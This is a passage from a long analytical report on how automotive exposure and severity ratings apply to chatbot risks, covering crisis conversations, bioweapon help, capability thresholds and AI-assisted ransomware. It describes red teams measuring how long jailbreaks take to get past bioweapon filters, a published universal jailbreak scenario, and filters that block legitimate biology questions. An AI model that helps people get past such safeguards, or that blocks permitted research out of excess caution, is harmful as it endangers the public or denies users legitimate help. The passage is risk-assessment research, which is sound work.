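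The study also bears on controllability, because someone who is grateful for a misleading reply is unlikely to guard against it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these people showed no regret. People who regretted sending a message drafted by Claude gave lower ratings, but their regret came too late to stop them from sending it.

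Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they cannot tell whether the severely vulnerable conversations came from thousands of people or from a much smaller group who returned every day. OpenAI's figures do count people, but only within a week. To rate exposure for the people most affected, an analyst would need to know how many users have one, ten or a hundred days of crisis in a year. OpenAI would have to follow users for months to find out, which is in tension with its promise to keep safety summaries only for a limited time.

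### When the conversation helps

A conversation about a crisis is not a harm caused by the model. The 1.2 million people in OpenAI's data showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT. Anthropic's figure of one in 300 conversations likewise describes the user's state, regardless of how Claude replied. Some of these people may have felt better afterwards or called a crisis line because the model suggested it. Like the burden estimate for US teenagers, these figures don't account for any good a reply may do.

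The disempowerment grades come closer to measuring harm because they also assess the model's replies. They still measure only potential, which Sharma and colleagues compare to a doctor's influence over a patient, dangerous only if the doctor misuses it. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted or that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

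Exposure is not the same as harm, for cars or for chatbots. Driving on a wet road, for example, usually ends well. A carmaker can safely reduce exposure by restricting where a function works, as BMW does by limiting its system to traffic jams. A chatbot that refused to talk to suicidal people would reduce its exposure to almost nothing, but it might leave some of them with nobody to talk to.

The possible benefit of these conversations does not justify a lower ASIL. Engineers who rate the danger of an airbag going off without a crash do not subtract the lives that airbags save. Suppose that, among 1.2 million people in crisis, a chatbot helps to prevent one death per 100,000 people and contributes to one per 200,000. That is 12 deaths prevented and six contributed to. Ending these conversations would avoid the six deaths but no longer prevent the 12, whereas making the replies more reliable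 could avoid the six and still prevent the 12.

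## Help with biological weapons as a severity outlier

Help with a biological weapon could kill people who have never used the model, because some diseases spread from person to person, whereas a harmful reply to a suicidal user mainly endangers that user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population. Help with a biological weapon can be a severity outlier, a rare use whose possible harm is so large that it can outweigh the expected harm of all common uses.

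### One message in a billion

Suppose a chatbot handles 936 billion messages a year, based on ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 18 billion a week. Use A could be a type of medical question, and use B could be requests for help with a biological weapon. The other inputs in the table are invented.

| | Use A | Use B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Messages per year | 936 million | 936 |
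| Chance that a message leads to a fatal event | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Deaths per event | 1 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | about 94 | about 936 |

B is a million times rarer than A, but its expected death toll is ten times as high. Each use's share multiplied by its deaths per event is 10⁻³, so the ranking depends entirely on the chance that a message leads to a fatal event. If that chance were a hundred times lower for B, at 10⁻⁸, B's expected toll would be about nine deaths a year, a tenth of A's.

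The provider cannot estimate this chance from its traffic. Even at 10⁻⁶, the higher value, B would cause a disaster only about once in 1,070 years, so a decade without one is almost as likely as it would be at 10⁻⁸. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a chance of 10⁻⁶ would take three million such messages without a disaster, or about 3,200 years of traffic.

Even B's share would be hard to measure. A random sample of a million messages would contain 0.001 cases of B on average. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a million would produce 936,000 false alarms a year, a thousand for every real case. Attackers also have reason to hide, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, a post about one of its Claude models, warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

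Part of the missing number is how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, which researchers can measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small models 313 harmful questions. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

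To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then corrected for how likely the original model was to produce each answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If each try has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. But Angell and colleagues only classify answers as harmful or not. The 10⁻⁶ in the example also includes the chance that the person means to do harm and succeeds, which no test of the model's answers can measure.

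### Where the severity scale stops

The highest severity class in ISO 26262, S3, covers both a single death and a million deaths. Both uses have shares below 1%, so they fall in E2 under ISO's time method. With C3 for controllability, both are rated ASIL B. Use B would get the same rating if each event killed one person.

The frequency method rates B even lower, at ASIL A, because fewer than one user in 700,000 would send such a message in a year, which makes the situation E1. An analyst who considered the situation "incredible" could choose E0, and B would then get no ASIL.

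Treating different death tolls alike is tolerable for cars because a crash can kill only people in or near the vehicles involved. If S3 treats one death and five deaths alike, the error is a factor of five, which is less than the tenfold difference between neighbouring exposure classes. The error is a factor of a million for help with biological weapons (B).

Crashes also happen separately and in large numbers. If a rare fault affects a million cars, investigators will probably see some crashes before most of the harm is done, and the manufacturer can recall the remaining cars. A provider can withdraw a model too, but that would not stop an epidemic that had already begun.

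Even if the scale had more severity classes, exposure per user would be a poor fit for help with biological weapons. A fault that matters only on ice poses little risk to a driver who rarely drives on it. Most people will never ask a chatbot about weapons, but they could still be harmed by someone who does.

### A separate limit for each level of severity

Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a method that uses exposure without letting minor and severe harms offset each other. A regulator sets a maximum rate λ for each severity level. No type of scenario, such as another car cutting in, may cause events of at least that severity more often than λ. If the scenario occurs at rate e, the largest acceptable share of occurrences that end so badly is

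λ / e

Suppose the limit for fatal crashes is one in ten million hours of driving. If a scenario occurs once an hour, at most one occurrence in ten million may end in a fatal crash. If it occurs once in 100 hours, at most one in 100,000 may. Rarer scenarios can therefore have a higher failure rate, as they can under ISO 26262, but a reduction in scratches does not allow for more fatal crashes.

Myers and Saigol use ISO's four severity levels as an example, but a regulator could add more. Suppose a regulator allowed each use of a chatbot to cause up to 1,000 fatal events a year, and one event in 100,000 years that kills a million people or more. Use A passes with 94 events a year. The acceptable chance per message for use B is 10⁻⁵ / 936, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. B exceeds the limit almost a hundredfold at the original chance of 10⁻⁶ per message, and just passes at 10⁻⁸.

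The verdict still depends on the unknown number, but no longer on a comparison with A. If only expected deaths counted, a provider could double B's risk as long as it prevented 937 deaths elsewhere, but a separate limit would forbid this.

The argument for using expected value is that every death counts equally. With B at 10⁻⁸, halving A's risk would save about 47 lives a year, while eliminating B's would save nine. Someone who spent the money on B would have to argue that a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones. Arguably they are, since a pandemic also disrupts society and the economy, and nobody can undo it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines limits by both likelihood and severity, which is compatible with either approach.

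A regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. In one example from Myers and Saigol, the limit is one severe crash in ten million simulated runs. Completing ten million runs without a severe crash does not show that a vehicle meets the limit, because a vehicle exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of doing the same. Two severe crashes would not show that it exceeds the limit, either, so the result depends on whether the regulator assumes the vehicle is safe or unsafe until testing shows otherwise. For B, direct proof would require about 280 million messages without a disaster, or 300,000 years of traffic.

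When severe accidents are too rare to count, Myers and Saigol suggest looking at minor ones. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly says that people will probably notice small-scale misuse of AI before large-scale misuse. Anthropic expects this for chemical weapons, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, but it warns that there may be no early signs for biological weapons. A record without minor biological incidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

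### Capability thresholds

The leading developers act on what a model could help someone do, without waiting for dangerous requests to reach a certain share of traffic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon. The policy suggests there may be only hundreds of such specialists.

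Neither threshold includes how often people ask, but Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model includes how much an organisation relies on the model and which sensitive systems the model can access. These factors are relevant because a model's opportunities for sabotage depend on where it works, as in the review of DeepMind's safety case.

OpenAI has two capability levels for each type of risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as enough to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI considers the likelihood of severe harm when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation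 of its approach.

Developers can test capability before release, when there is no traffic to count. If a model can help with a biological weapon, a few requests may be enough. Anthropic's report argues that the consequences of a biological attack make the expected harm substantial even if attempts are fairly rare.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe risk management as reducing likelihood and severity to an acceptable level, and warn that new safety practices for AI often do not fit established frameworks. A capability is neither a likelihood nor a severity, so to assess the risk it poses, an analyst still has to estimate how many people would try to use it and how often they would succeed.

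In one of Anthropic's tests, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio between the scores, 2.5, was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant made errors that would have prevented success. Nobody can convert these scores into a probability of success for a project that lasts months. Anthropic says that it is uncertain how skilled real attackers are and that experts disagree about how much practical laboratory experience matters.

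Anthropic introduced stronger protections when it released Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. By August 2026, according to Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the lower threshold.

The thresholds can be vague. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI's High level for biology does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices. These readings differ by a factor of 10,000, and a factor of 100 was enough to reverse the order of A and B. A severity threshold can also have the same fault as S3. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as "systemic" if one incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1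 billion in property damage, which puts 51 deaths and a million deaths in the same category.

Developers do not always stop after crossing a threshold, either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

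#### Counting people with unfiltered access

Anthropic's main protection is a set of filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic exempts some users whose work requires it. In February 2026, the exempt users included up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company and a few hundred others, not counting users of a version for government staff with security clearances. The number of exempt users is more relevant to this risk than a share of messages, because each one can get answers that the filters would block for everyone else.

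The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in these protections, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. If one chat in a billion were dangerous, we would expect 0.13 dangerous chats among the 133 million. But that rate is a made-up figure for the general public, and contractors may be more or less likely to have dangerous chats. To assess the gap, an analyst would need to know how many contractors there were, whether Anthropic had vetted them, and what they could ask.

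### Counting attempts instead of messages

A count of 936 messages could come from 936 curious people who each ask one question or from nine people who each ask about a hundred. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the nine would be a much greater concern. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) therefore estimates the number of serious attempts. It defines an attempt as a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

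The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The chance of success after time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates R for a world with the assistant and for a world without it, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

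As an invented example, suppose there are five attempts a year and a success would kill a million people:

| | Average chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 in 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.2 in 10,000 | 600 | 100 |

Safeguards lower the chance of success by slowing attackers down. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get around the safeguards, and measures how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. If an attacker needs 50 answers at one a day, and getting past the safeguards adds 20 days in total, the chance of success on day 70 is what it would have been on day 50 without them. Some attackers will give up before then.

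The formula does not include the chatbot's total traffic. If students sent enough extra messages about homework to double the total, the share of dangerous messages would fall by half, but the number of attackers would not change. A falling share could therefore be mistaken for falling exposure when the risk was the same.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attacks take time to prepare. A developer that responded within a month could keep the risk below that level. This approach does not work for harms that someone could cause within days, and they leave that problem open.

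The inputs are much less certain than the formula makes them look. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and the calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed, although an easier method might tempt more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. It at least shows which estimates matter, since ten times as many attempts would mean ten times the expected harm, whatever the usage shares were.

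### Could any imaginable catastrophe dominate?

If an analyst does not require observed frequencies, someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Suppose 1% of messages, or 9.36 billion a year, are about astrology, and someone claims that each has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of leading to the death of all eight billion people. The expected toll is 9.36 billion × 10⁻¹⁵ × 8 billion, or about 75,000 deaths a year, which is 80 times the toll of B. No provider could disprove this claim from its traffic. Ranking uses by severity alone has the same problem, because an inventive enough person can connect any subject to human extinction.

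*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a milder version of this objection. It concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns about biology, and recommended studying the whole chain of steps between a model's answer and a real attack. It explicitly based that conclusion on the models and studies of the time.

One reply is to require a plausible, testable mechanism. Nobody can say how a horoscope would lead to extinction, but a biological weapons attack involves specific steps, and researchers can test whether a model helps with them. If the model fails at a necessary step, the risk estimate goes down, as it did when Khlaaf and colleagues assessed Codex. Anthropic applies a similar test in a policy proposal covering four categories of risk where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

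Separate limits for each severity level also help, because raising an imagined toll from a million to eight billion makes no difference if the highest level is "a million deaths or more". The astrology disaster would happen 9.36 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, just within the invented limit of 10⁻⁵. But somebody could exceed the limit by claiming a chance of 10⁻¹⁴, so the analyst would still have to ask for evidence.

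These replies deal with astrology, but they don't settle how large the risk from biological weapons is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models already increase the risk, and that safety assessments create false confidence by relying on attackers' lack of practical experience. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts think AI's contribution is hard to quantify because of uncertain biological data and the role of practical experience. Anthropic cites Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks, but in February 2026 it rated the risk from its own models as "very low but not negligible".

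Caution also has drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Anthropic's post on biology safeguards gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about toxins would obstruct such work.

Usage data can help estimate how many legitimate messages a filter blocks. If 1% of the 936 billion messages concern biology and a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand of them, it blocks about 9.4 million legitimate messages a year, or 10,000 for every dangerous one in use B. A provider can estimate its own figure by checking a sample of blocked messages. Among filters that stop dangerous requests equally well, it can then choose the one that blocks the fewest legitimate requests.

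## AI-assisted cyberattacks and the attacker's choice of target

Exposure ratings work only if nobody chooses the dangerous situation on purpose, and attackers do choose it. Past cyberattacks are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often people will use a language model for hacking, even though they happen every day, unlike biological attacks, which are too rare to count.

Suppose a flaw in a car's software is dangerous only in service mode, which the car is in 0.1% of the time. If the flaw causes a fault at a random moment, there is a 0.1% chance that the car is in service mode. But a thief who knows about the flaw can wait outside a garage or find a way to switch the mode on. The 0.1% figure helps estimate how long the thief would have to wait, but it is little help in estimating how likely the theft is.

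### How carmakers rate an attack

Carmakers deal with deliberate attacks under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO developed with the engineering association SAE International. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), engineers first identify what needs protecting, describe how someone could compromise it, and rate the impact on road users. They then look for attack paths, rate how feasible each one is, and combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

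The impact rating covers safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), engineers must derive the safety part from ISO 26262, but there is no exposure class. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) likewise gives impact and attack feasibility as the only two inputs to the risk value.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes an attack path as a set of "deliberate actions". Attack feasibility has four levels, from very low to high. One way to rate it is to add up scores for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it requires, the attacker's knowledge of the target, and the window of opportunity. Another is to consider only how close the attacker has to get, so an attack over a network rates higher than one that requires touching a car.

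The window of opportunity is the closest factor to exposure, but it is only one of five. A flaw that works only in service mode gives the thief a narrow window, which matters because the attack then takes more effort, not because service mode is rare in ordinary driving.

When several paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility among them. Suppose there are ten ways to break into a car. Nine would take an expert several months, and the tenth would take an amateur an hour. A thief will choose the tenth, so an average over all ten would make the car look more secure than it is.

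*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), for example, gives a risk value of 5 to a highly feasible attack with the worst impact, and a 3 to one with the same impact but low feasibility. If a language model allowed amateurs to carry out an attack that used to require experts, the value could rise from 3 to 5 before anyone had used the model that way. An analyst would need to know how much time and expertise the model saves, but not what share of its users ask about hacking.

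Feasibility does not show how many attacks to expect, though. An easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out can get the same feasibility rating as one that thousands of criminals attempt every day. An analyst still needs some kind of frequency to estimate total harm.

### The SaferAI risk models

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate such frequencies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a scenario that specifies the attacker, the target and the method. The expected damage per year is then

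R = A × n × P × D

A is the number of attackers, n is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. An attacker has to complete every step to succeed, so analysts calculate P by estimating the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiplying these probabilities.

The researchers separate A from n because AI could affect them in different ways. It might attract people who could not have carried out an attack before, or allow existing criminals to work faster. They first estimate all four factors without AI and then ask how AI would change each one.

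Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios, from company invoice redirection by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured types of attack that were already common. The methodology paper acknowledges that this could leave out new kinds of attack that AI makes possible.

### Where the frequencies come from

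One scenario involves ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent the software from larger criminal organisations, which makes them "affiliates". They break into small and medium-sized firms through known software flaws, encrypt the files and also threaten to publish stolen data. No one has a register of such groups, so the researchers worked down from a rough total:

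| Who is counted | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | Three large organisations with 150 each, five smaller ones with 50 each | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Those that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both encrypt and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that break in through a software flaw | 29% | about 10 |

The 29% comes from a survey of ransomware incidents, but the one-third is an assumption. With more extreme assumptions, the team puts the 90% range at 1 to 40 groups.

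The researchers estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways. Ten people would have time for about 150 attempts a year. Past successes, at an assumed success rate of 10%, suggested 350. A group that needs one ransom a month to stay motivated would have to make 400. They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The estimate of 350 attempts a year depends on whether an affiliate is a person or a group. The researchers assume three to four successes per person and multiply by ten people. But some of their evidence is per affiliate, including a figure of about three victims a year for each affiliate of the ransomware organisation LockBit, and many affiliates in the count of attackers are whole groups. If a group of ten has three or four successes a year, it makes about 35 attempts, not 350.

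The number of attempts per criminal depends even more on what counts as an attempt. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 per criminal by the researchers' calculation. Such counts probably include every phishing email or automated scan. The researchers count only attempts to exploit a flaw the attacker has already found, and their historical estimate is 35 per person. The first figure is more than 4,000 times the second, though both could describe the same criminals.

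The most likely values give 10 × 200 = 2,000 attempts a year. The most likely chances of success for the nine technical steps include 60% for getting in and 65% for moving through the network. Multiplying all nine gives about 6.4%, or 128 successful intrusions. If 30% of victims pay, the criminals collect about 38 ransoms. The low ends of the two frequency ranges give 75 attempts, and the high ends give 20,000. The two frequencies are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the number of attempts is very uncertain even before the model accounts for AI.

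To test whether expert review would catch errors, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is reassuring about the probabilities. But the team did not run the same test on the number of groups or attempts, which are harder to check because criminals do not publish their failed attempts.

### What the experts expected AI to change

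Murray and colleagues then asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the ransomware scenario. The experts considered hypothetical models of increasing ability, each described by the hardest task it could solve on one of two hacking benchmarks. For each model, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of ability, for a total of 50 estimates per round.

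This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the factors most like exposure were still the hardest to agree on.

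With the best AI of October 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken, the modelled risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to hacking.

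None of the four factors consistently drove the increase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the increase as coming from new capabilities in some scenarios and from faster work or lower barriers to entry in others. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even with a perfect count of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for debate.

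The method also estimates the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues note that better odds would probably attract more attackers. If AI doubled the 6.4% success rate and the number of groups stayed at ten, they would carry out 256 successful intrusions a year. If the better odds also attracted ten more groups, the total would be 512.

### Attempts compared with messages

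The SaferAI risk models contain no usage shares, but providers' data could help in at least two places. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to a language model's abilities, and suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers will get past its safeguards. A provider could estimate that factor from tests and from accounts it has caught. It could also count the separate groups behind those accounts, which would give a minimum for the number of attackers using its service.

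A share of messages would be much less useful. Here is an invented example for a chatbot with 936 billion messages a year, the annual volume used earlier for ChatGPT:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 |
| Messages per attempt | 500 | 50 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Messages about attacks | 1 million | 400,000 |
| Share of all messages | 1.1 in a million | 0.4 in a million |

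In the second year, a better model does more work per instruction, so attackers need fewer messages for each attempt. The number of attempts quadruples, but their share of messages falls by 60%. Measured by share of use, the situation rates E2 on the automotive scale in both years.

Researchers also have to identify attackers' messages correctly. Security staff test their own networks with the same methods that criminals use and may ask a model the same questions, so a topic such as "computer security" includes messages from people who prevent attacks as well as people who carry them out. If a company hires more testers, the topic's share of usage goes up, though the company has probably become safer.

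### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes the findings, which the agency published in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents with software originally designed for security testing. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capabilities, but that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

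Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were finding many more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are not about quite the same thing, since an attacker can use AI to exploit an old flaw. Still, anyone relying on past exploitation rates at the start of November would have had little reason to expect a surge.

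According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At 200 a month, 16 days would bring about 105 reports, so the October rate was roughly eight times as high. For comparison, OpenAI's forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour by its models were off by a median factor of 1.5.

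Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many. Even if the spring rate had continued for other kinds of attack, the remaining 725 or so reports would not necessarily involve AI. A flaw in one widely used program can expose many companies at once, and a break-in at one supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports. Companies may also have become quicker to notice or report breaches. The NCSC's statement is more direct evidence about AI, but the agency gave no number, so the statement does not show how much of the rise came from new attackers and how much from existing ones making more attempts.

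In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. That would mostly raise the number of attempts. In the SaferAI models, attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of a change in risk, because Claude predicted that limited infrastructure and fear of arrest would hold criminals back. The autumn reports are some evidence that those limits are weaker than it predicted.

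#### Why the past is a poor guide

Attack rates can change abruptly because criminals compare costs with likely gains. In the ransomware figures, for example, attackers have a 6.4% chance of breaking in and then a 30% chance of being paid, so about 1.9% of attempts bring in money. If a small firm would pay $20,000, an attempt is worth about $310 on average after the ransomware provider takes its 20% share. If the attempt takes five days' work at a salary of $30,000 a year, it costs about $580, so attacking such firms loses money.

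If AI cuts the work to one day, the cost falls to about $115 and the attack becomes profitable. Nothing about the firm has changed, and it may never have been attacked before. But every group that makes the same calculation now has a reason to attack thousands of similar firms. An estimate based on how often criminals had attacked these firms would still be close to zero shortly before the attacks began.

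Murray and colleagues point out a related problem with measuring AI's effect as a multiple of a baseline. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of new attacks directly, with no history to guide them. They also warn that sources more than a year old may no longer describe current crime, and much of the baseline data they used was two or three years old.

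Attack feasibility would not have predicted the autumn rise either. The attackers used known weaknesses and already had comparable tools, so engineers might have rated many of these attacks as highly feasible before September. A rating already at the top of the scale cannot rise when the same attack becomes ten times cheaper. Feasibility is useful for deciding which weakness to fix, since it treats every weakness as something an attacker may find. Planning for the number of victims requires estimating the number of attackers and attempts, and updating that estimate as costs change.

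### Attacks that providers cannot see

The NCSC attributed the lower costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anybody can download an open model, and if criminals run it on their own computers, neither its developer nor any other company has a record of what they ask. A provider therefore can't include these messages in its usage shares, however well it samples or classifies its own conversations.

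With resold access, messages do pass through the provider's computers, but a reseller can send requests from many criminals through one account on the provider's programming interface (API). The provider may see what looks like a single busy customer and won't know how many attackers are behind it. Public usage studies can miss this traffic altogether. The large ChatGPT study, for instance, covered only the consumer service.

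Attackers respond to safeguards, so the share of misuse hidden from a provider can change. If that share stayed constant, the provider could still follow the trend despite the missing data. Suppose 100 criminal groups use AI, 60 of them through one provider. The provider improves its filters, and 50 of the 60 switch to open models. The provider's records show an 83% fall in the number of groups misusing its service, although all 100 groups continue their attacks.

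The fall does mean that the provider's own model contributes less to crime, and moving to open models may slow attackers down if those models are worse. But a regulator who used the provider's records to measure all AI-assisted crime would mistakenly conclude that the problem was nearly solved. To measure the total, the regulator would need reports from victims and the investigators they hire, who can sometimes recognise the tools an attacker used. The NCSC, for example, could name Artex as the framework receiving the most attention without access to any provider's logs.

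Victims' reports have gaps too, because some firms never notice a break-in and others don't disclose it. Murray and colleagues nevertheless think that data from security companies could test their predictions. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will increase substantially once AI can solve all the tasks on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. They expect companies that track attackers to notice the increase. But it would be hard to attribute the increase to AI, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

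## New features that changed what people used the models for

An exposure shift is a change in how often a use occurs, caused by releasing, pricing, restricting or improving the system itself. For example, criminals attack more firms when AI makes attacks cheaper, and ordinary users change their habits when a chatbot improves, becomes cheaper or stops refusing something. Most car functions don't cause an exposure shift, but a new image generator leads people to make more images, so last year's usage shares may be wrong for next year's model.

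### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2025

ChatGPT's traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025), which summarizes Chatterji and colleagues' large study of ChatGPT. They found that work-related messages grew steadily and other messages grew faster. The figures in the table are the shares multiplied by the daily totals.

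| Use | Share, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Messages a day, 2024 | Messages a day, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not for work | 53% | 73% | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
| For work | 47% | 27% | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 63 million | 630 million | 10 times |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 162 million | 630 million | 3.9 times |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 54 million | 131 million | 2.4 times |
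| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 9 million | 184 million | 20 times |

The topic shares are for July of each year and the totals are for June, so the figures in the last four rows are approximate.

Technical help, which is mostly programming, lost more than half its share, yet the number of such messages more than doubled. Total traffic grew 5.8 times, so the share would have had to fall below about 2.1% before the number of messages fell. In general, the number of messages of one kind grows by

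(growth in total traffic) × (new share / old share)

For technical help, this is 5.8 × (5 / 12), or about 2.4.

The automotive exposure classes would have given a misleading picture of the year. Technical help would have dropped from E4 to E3, while multimedia would have stayed in E3 despite growing twentyfold. Yet a programmer who asked ChatGPT the same number of questions in both years had the same exposure. Technical help's share fell because other people were sending more messages about other things, and some programmers had probably moved to coding agents outside the sample.

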